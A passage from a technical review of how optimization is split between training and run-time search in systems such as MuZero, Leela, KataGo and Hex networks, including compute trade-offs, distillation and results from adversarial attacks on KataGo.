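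The effect of extra run-time steps is easier to test. Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban network began to benefit from extra steps at about the same stage of training as its internal plans appeared, which suggests that it uses the extra time to plan. But extra steps help any calculation that works by repetition, including the doublings in Dong and colleagues' problem, so a benefit is evidence of repeated computation but not necessarily of comparison of alternatives. A network could also finish a shallow search in one pass, so the lack of a benefit doesn't rule out search.

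The most direct evidence of search would be scores for rejected candidates, and of these three policies, only the Sokoban network is known to have them. Leela's network also predicts who will win, so one could look for such scores along the two lines of play that Cruz found.

A probe could test whether the activations already contain the value that the network would give to the position at the end of each line of play. Researchers could then change one of those values and see whether the network's choice of move changes accordingly.

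Existing results suggest that the network doesn't make this comparison reliably. In almost all of Leela's forgotten puzzles, the network assigns a higher value to the right move than to the one it plays, so it can't have chosen its move by comparing values. But these puzzles were selected because the network fails them, and only a small share of ordinary puzzles are like them, so the network may still compare values in other positions.

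## How optimization is divided between training and use

A program can compare moves by trying each one and scoring the result, which Leela's network seems not to do. It can make this comparison during play, or during training so that the network learns the outcome. All the systems in earlier sections try out actions or plans during training, but they differ in what their weights store and in how much they still search during use.

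| System | Candidates during training | What the weights keep | Search left in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit MPC | An optimizer solves the problem for all states at once | A formula for each region | None, apart from finding the region |
| Quadrotor network | A trajectory optimizer improves flights, with a penalty for actions the network wouldn't take | Responses to sensor readings | None |
| Hex and Go networks | Tree search compares moves, guided by the latest network | Move probabilities and values | Tree search over moves |
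| TD-MPC2 | MPPI compares plans to collect data, and the policy learns from estimated values | A model, values and a policy | 512 three-step plans in each round |
| BMPC | MPPI compares plans, and the policy imitates the result | The same parts, with a stronger policy | The same, or none where the policy is good enough |
| Chess transformer | Stockfish searches after every legal move | A win estimate for each move | One step, over the legal moves |
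| Leela's policy network | Tree search compares moves | Move preferences and some look-ahead | None outside the network |
| Language models | The model writes several answers and a checker scores them | Higher probability for answers that pass | Attempts within the written reasoning, sometimes whole answers |
| Sokoban network | The network tries moves in play, without a planner | A procedure for building routes | Routes, inside the network |

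The last column gives a typical setup, which engineers can often change after training. Switching off the search lowers AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo, and switching off MPPI lowers TD-MPC2's score on Humanoid Run from 344 to 65. Engineers can also add a tree search to Leela's policy network, which is how Leela normally plays.

### What search contributed in MuZero

MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose the actions that produce training data, and to choose actions in the final test. In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues enabled each of these uses separately in eight tasks: three arcade-style games, Sokoban, nine-by-nine Go, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body.

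| Deep search used for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (targets from one step of look-ahead) | 46.7% |
| Targets only | 68.5% |
| Data only | 66.7% |
| Targets and data | 90.3% |
| Targets, data and the final test | 100% (by definition) |

Search during training accounted for roughly four fifths of the improvement over the one-step version. Better targets and better data each added about 20 points alone, and together they added 44, so neither made the other redundant. Targets mattered more than data in Go, Sokoban and a running task, but less in the other five tasks.

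Search at test time usually added little to the performance of trained agents. Excluding Go, the gain was 7.4 percentage points. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot (a two-link pendulum that must be swung upright), where search at test time was sometimes crucial.

Longer searches didn't reliably help either. With 625 simulations per move, the agents scored a median of 4.7 points less than with their usual number. Errors in the learned model may have accumulated, but the model can't have been the only limit, because planning with the real simulator raised scores by only about 2 points. In Sokoban, trying all five actions and taking the one with the highest value did much worse than the raw policy, although the same procedure makes Leela stronger at chess. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the Sokoban result to value errors for actions that the policy rarely takes.

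Search also could not make up for a large shortfall in training. On unfamiliar kinds of maze, planning with the real simulator improved agents that had trained on only a few mazes, but they still performed far worse than they would have with direct training on the new mazes.

The original MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019), found that the value of search depends on the task. In Atari games, the policy played well without search, and the small gains from search leveled off at around 100 simulations. In Go, strength kept rising with up to ten seconds of search per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. Search with the learned model was as good as search with the real rules.

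The closest later check suggests a larger role for search during use. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023, *What model does MuZero learn?*) trained 80 agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. Throughout training, the agents performed much better with search than with their raw policies alone. The study isn't a replication of Hamrick and colleagues' work, since the tasks differ and it didn't separate the effects of search on training targets from its effects on training data. Hamrick and colleagues may have found a smaller gain because their policies had nearly converged, which left search little to improve.

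He, Moerland and colleagues also found that the learned model predicts rewards well only for actions the agent is likely to take. When they replaced the value network with simulated play and removed the policy's guidance from the search, planning with the learned model failed completely in two of the three tasks. MuZero's search therefore depends on the trained policy as well as the learned model, because the policy keeps the search to actions whose rewards the model can predict.

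### Trading training for search in Hex

The balance between training and use has varied widely. IBM's Deep Blue, a 1990s chess computer, evaluated over 100 million positions per second with hand-written rules. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that Deep Blue did most of its computation during play. AlphaGo Zero moved much of that computation into training.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between computation in training and computation in play. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards of different sizes and saved copies throughout training. He then tested a selection of the nine-by-nine copies with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes. At a fixed playing strength, a tenfold increase in training computation reduced the computation needed in play by a factor of about fifteen. This trade-off continued until the tree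 had a single node, which means no search.

Jones had expected computation during play to be much more effective, because a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them. That advantage does show up in the absolute amounts. Suppose training costs 10¹⁸ operations and each move costs 10¹². Ten times the training adds 9 × 10¹⁸ operations and reduces the cost of a move to about 6.7 × 10¹⁰, which saves 9.3 × 10¹¹ per move. The extra training pays off after

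9 × 10¹⁸ / 9.3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9.6 million moves.

A player who makes 40 moves per game would need about 240,000 games to save as much compute as the extra training used. If the same trade-off continued, another tenfold increase in training would require 150 times as many moves, because the extra training would use ten times as much compute and save one-fifteenth as much per move.

| Training operations | Operations per move | Moves needed to beat the row above |
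|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10¹² | – |
| 10¹⁹ | 6.7 × 10¹⁰ | 9.6 million |
| 10²⁰ | 4.4 × 10⁹ | 1.4 billion |

An amount of training between those in two neighboring rows can require fewer total operations than either row. At 9.6 million moves, the first two rows both require about 1.06 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, but tripling the original training would reduce the total to about 5.6 × 10¹⁸. Under this trade-off, the operations per move are inversely proportional to training raised to the power 1.18. Setting the derivative of the total to zero shows that the total is lowest when training uses 1.18 times as many operations as all the moves together, which is a nearly even split.

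This calculation counts only operations. A robot with one millisecond per decision may need the extra training even if it makes few decisions. The exchange rate also comes from one small game in which the best networks reached perfect play, so it may be quite different in other settings.

### A yardstick for run-time search

Jones noticed that a Hex player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. A player with n draws beats one with m draws with probability n/(n + m), so a player with ten times as many draws wins 10 games in 11, an advantage of exactly 400 Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this figure as a yardstick because it is the gain from ten times the computation under independent sampling.

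By this measure, a good tree search starts out far better than independent sampling. The KataGo ratings given earlier imply a gain of about 760 Elo per tenfold increase between 8 and 4,096 simulations. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, going from 100 to 1,000 simulations added 469 Elo, but the next two tenfold increases added only 189 and 137. The longest of these searches evaluated up to 16 positions in parallel, which can make a search less selective, so these figures may slightly exaggerate the diminishing returns.

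### Newer measurements

Which network is worth training can depend on whether it will be used with search. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that answer each question several times. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and generating one token for each of k answers takes about 2Nk. With 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token position, a 70-billion-parameter model can write one answer, while a one-billion-parameter model can write 70.

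If the small model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on one try, at least one of its 70 answers will be right for 97% of problems. If it has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 5%, but 70 tries will solve only half the problems. Roberts and colleagues therefore model both the average success rate and how success rates vary between problems.

They fitted their formulas to 106 saved models with 5 to 901 million parameters. A common guideline, called Chinchilla after a 2022 model, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. When the compute for repeated sampling is also counted, the best models are much smaller and train on far more tokens per parameter. Longer training improves every later answer without increasing the compute needed to generate it, whereas extra parameters increase the compute for each answer. They then trained such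 models, which beat Chinchilla-style models with the same compute budgets, even after fine-tuning. However, the tasks were simple, and the measure assumes that something can recognize a right answer among the k sampled answers.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) compared Connect Four networks of different sizes using the same computation per move, so larger networks searched less. Playing strength rose with network size up to a certain size, which was larger when more computation was available per move.

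*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* distilled its search results into a network 13 times smaller than the original. With 64 simulations each, the small network was 291 Elo weaker. When given the same time instead, it was still 166 Elo weaker. It could run only 186 simulations in that time because a smaller network doesn't run proportionally faster on real hardware. It matched the original's strength at 850 simulations, which use about the same arithmetic as the original's 64 but take more than four times as long. Whether a smaller network with more search is worthwhile can therefore depend on whether compute is measured in operations or in time.

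There is less evidence for language models. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) discusses the trade-off Jones measured, but says there was little evidence of a similar one for language models at the time, because the training runs needed to look for it take significant resources. Roberts and colleagues have since supplied some of the missing evidence, though only for models below a billion parameters.

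### Why the total isn't fixed

In Jones's results, more training replaces search only because he held playing strength constant. If the amount of search is held constant instead, more training generally makes the whole program stronger. These trade-offs therefore don't imply that a fixed quantity of optimization pressure is divided between training and use.

Distillation can also fail to transfer some of the benefit of the planner's computation to the weights. The cube-turning network, for example, succeeded much less often than the planner it learned from.

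Repeated distillation can compound the shift away from the original model. After four rounds of perfectly distilling best-of-2 sampling, a language model's KL divergence from the original is more than twice the sum of the divergences between successive rounds, because each round samples from a model that already favors the answers selected in the previous one.

After a policy has learned from a planner, the planner can use that policy to search again. MuZero's search improved its policy during training and its choices in the final test. Stronger KataGo networks gain about as much from extra search as weaker ones do. In language models, by contrast, training can reduce what a later search finds. Yue and colleagues' model solved fewer problems within 256 tries after reinforcement learning than before it. The same weights can also guide millions of decisions without being used up, so dividing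 the training computation by the number of decisions gives an average amount per decision but is a poor measure of how strongly training shaped each one.

The policy's gain over an untrained policy and the planner's gain over the policy do not determine each other, so measuring them separately is more informative.

### Reading and changing the objective

The division also affects how easily people can inspect and change what a system optimizes. Engineers can read the cost function that the planner used to steer Williams and colleagues' car. If they raise the penalty for hitting a barrier, the planner uses the new value in its next plan, a fortieth of a second later. Changing a policy distilled from that planner would normally require new labels and more training. For the chemical reactor, recomputing the labels alone would take about 37 hours on one processor thread.

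Finding out what a policy favors is also harder. Sandmann and colleagues needed thousands of puzzles and many interventions to identify Leela's preference for safe moves, and weakening that preference made the network fail some puzzles it had solved before.

Keeping the planner doesn't always keep the objective readable. TD-MPC2 keeps its planner, but most of its objective is stored in a learned value function. Even a clear objective may not be enough to predict how a system will behave. KataGo's objective is to win under published rules, yet it loses to some opponents that play Go badly.

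*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes two such opponents. The researchers trained both by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of KataGo, with the ability to query its network but not see its weights. The first opponent got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Without search, KataGo lost 99.9% of these games.

A few lines of code stopped this attack by allowing KataGo to pass only when every remaining legal move lay inside territory it could not lose. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games, while KataGo remained about as strong as before. The fix required no retraining, so the network would presumably still pass without the rule. The repair was easy because the mistake was a single, recognizable action. The second opponent, trained against KataGo with the new rule in place, exploited a misjudgment of whole positions, which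 is much harder to correct with a rule.

### Errors that outlast the planner

If engineers find that a drone is heavier than the planner's model specifies, they can improve the planner's next decision by correcting one number. A network trained on the planner's earlier choices keeps the error until someone retrains it. The same applies when the score is faulty, such as when a reward model overrates confident answers.

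When a network generates its own training data, an error can also reinforce itself. An early version of the program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* saved computation by searching less near the end of long games and leaving those positions out of the main training data. The network became poor at finishing games it was winning, so more games reached the move limit. The program used a shallow search's estimate as the result of those games, and these unreliable labels made the network still worse at finishing. At the worst point, about 30% of games hit the limit, and more than a third of new training positions were labeled with one of these estimates instead of a real result.

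Deleting the old positions didn't necessarily solve the problem, because the network had already learned from them and was choosing the moves in new games. The developer brought back full searches in endgames and added one at the cutoff. The network recovered, but other settings changed at the same time, so it's unclear how much each correction helped.

An inaccurate model doesn't always seriously harm planning at run time. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that MuZero plays Gomoku well even though its search trees contain impossible positions, including some past the end of the game. Search's ability to work around such errors seems to depend on whether another part of the system evaluates the position correctly.

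### How far search repairs KataGo's blind spot

KataGo's second weakness is a test of this with far more search than most systems can run. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Human amateurs easily beat this attacker, but KataGo usually estimates its own chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. It often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

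The table gives the attackers' win rates. A visit is one simulation in KataGo's search. The later results come from *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, which trained new attackers against improved networks.

| KataGo-style network under attack | Less search | More search |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% with no search | 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| 2023, after some training on ring positions | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 |
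| May 2024, after more such training | – | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense, first attacker | – | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| The same network, second attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | – | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Search helps KataGo against the attacker, but far less than it does in ordinary play. Going from no search to 4,096 visits adds about 2,400 Elo to KataGo's rating but lowers the original attacker's win rate by less than three percentage points. Between 4,096 and 10 million visits, the attacker's lead shrinks from about 620 Elo to 160. That is roughly 135 Elo per tenfold increase in search, well below the 400 that independent sampling would gain. The estimate is rough because the test at 10 million visits had only 50 games. At that setting, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware,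 so search alone isn't a practical defense.

Leela's forgotten puzzles were much easier to repair. The network ranked the right move too low but usually evaluated the resulting position correctly as winning, so searching 800 positions corrected 97.8% of the errors. KataGo's network misjudges the positions that its search needs to evaluate correctly, so the search gets overly favorable values until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the attacker chooses positions where KataGo fails, whereas the Leela puzzles came from a general collection. Still, the contrast suggests that run-time search repairs a policy's mistakes well when the value estimates are sound, and poorly when they are wrong about the same positions.

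Changing the weights helps, but so far only against attacks that resemble the training examples. KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning, even when the new network used only 32 visits. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 visits. The researchers' own nine rounds of attack and defense also ended with an attacker that beat the network. Training that attacker took about a quarter as much computation as training the network. The second attacker in the table needed less than 5% as much, though it almost never won when the network searched more.

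Comparing the network's activations on two positions showed where the problem might lie. The positions differed by one stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then differed strongly in a few channels of layer 26. Training on ring positions changed the same channels. Researchers can't yet use this finding to edit the mistake directly.

The researchers suspect that self-play training caused the weakness, since a transformer network has it too. KataGo learned from games against itself, so if it didn't know how to attack a ring, it had little reason to learn how to defend one. Those games used tree search, but the search relied on the network's own outputs, so it was unlikely to find the mistake and produce training data that would correct it.
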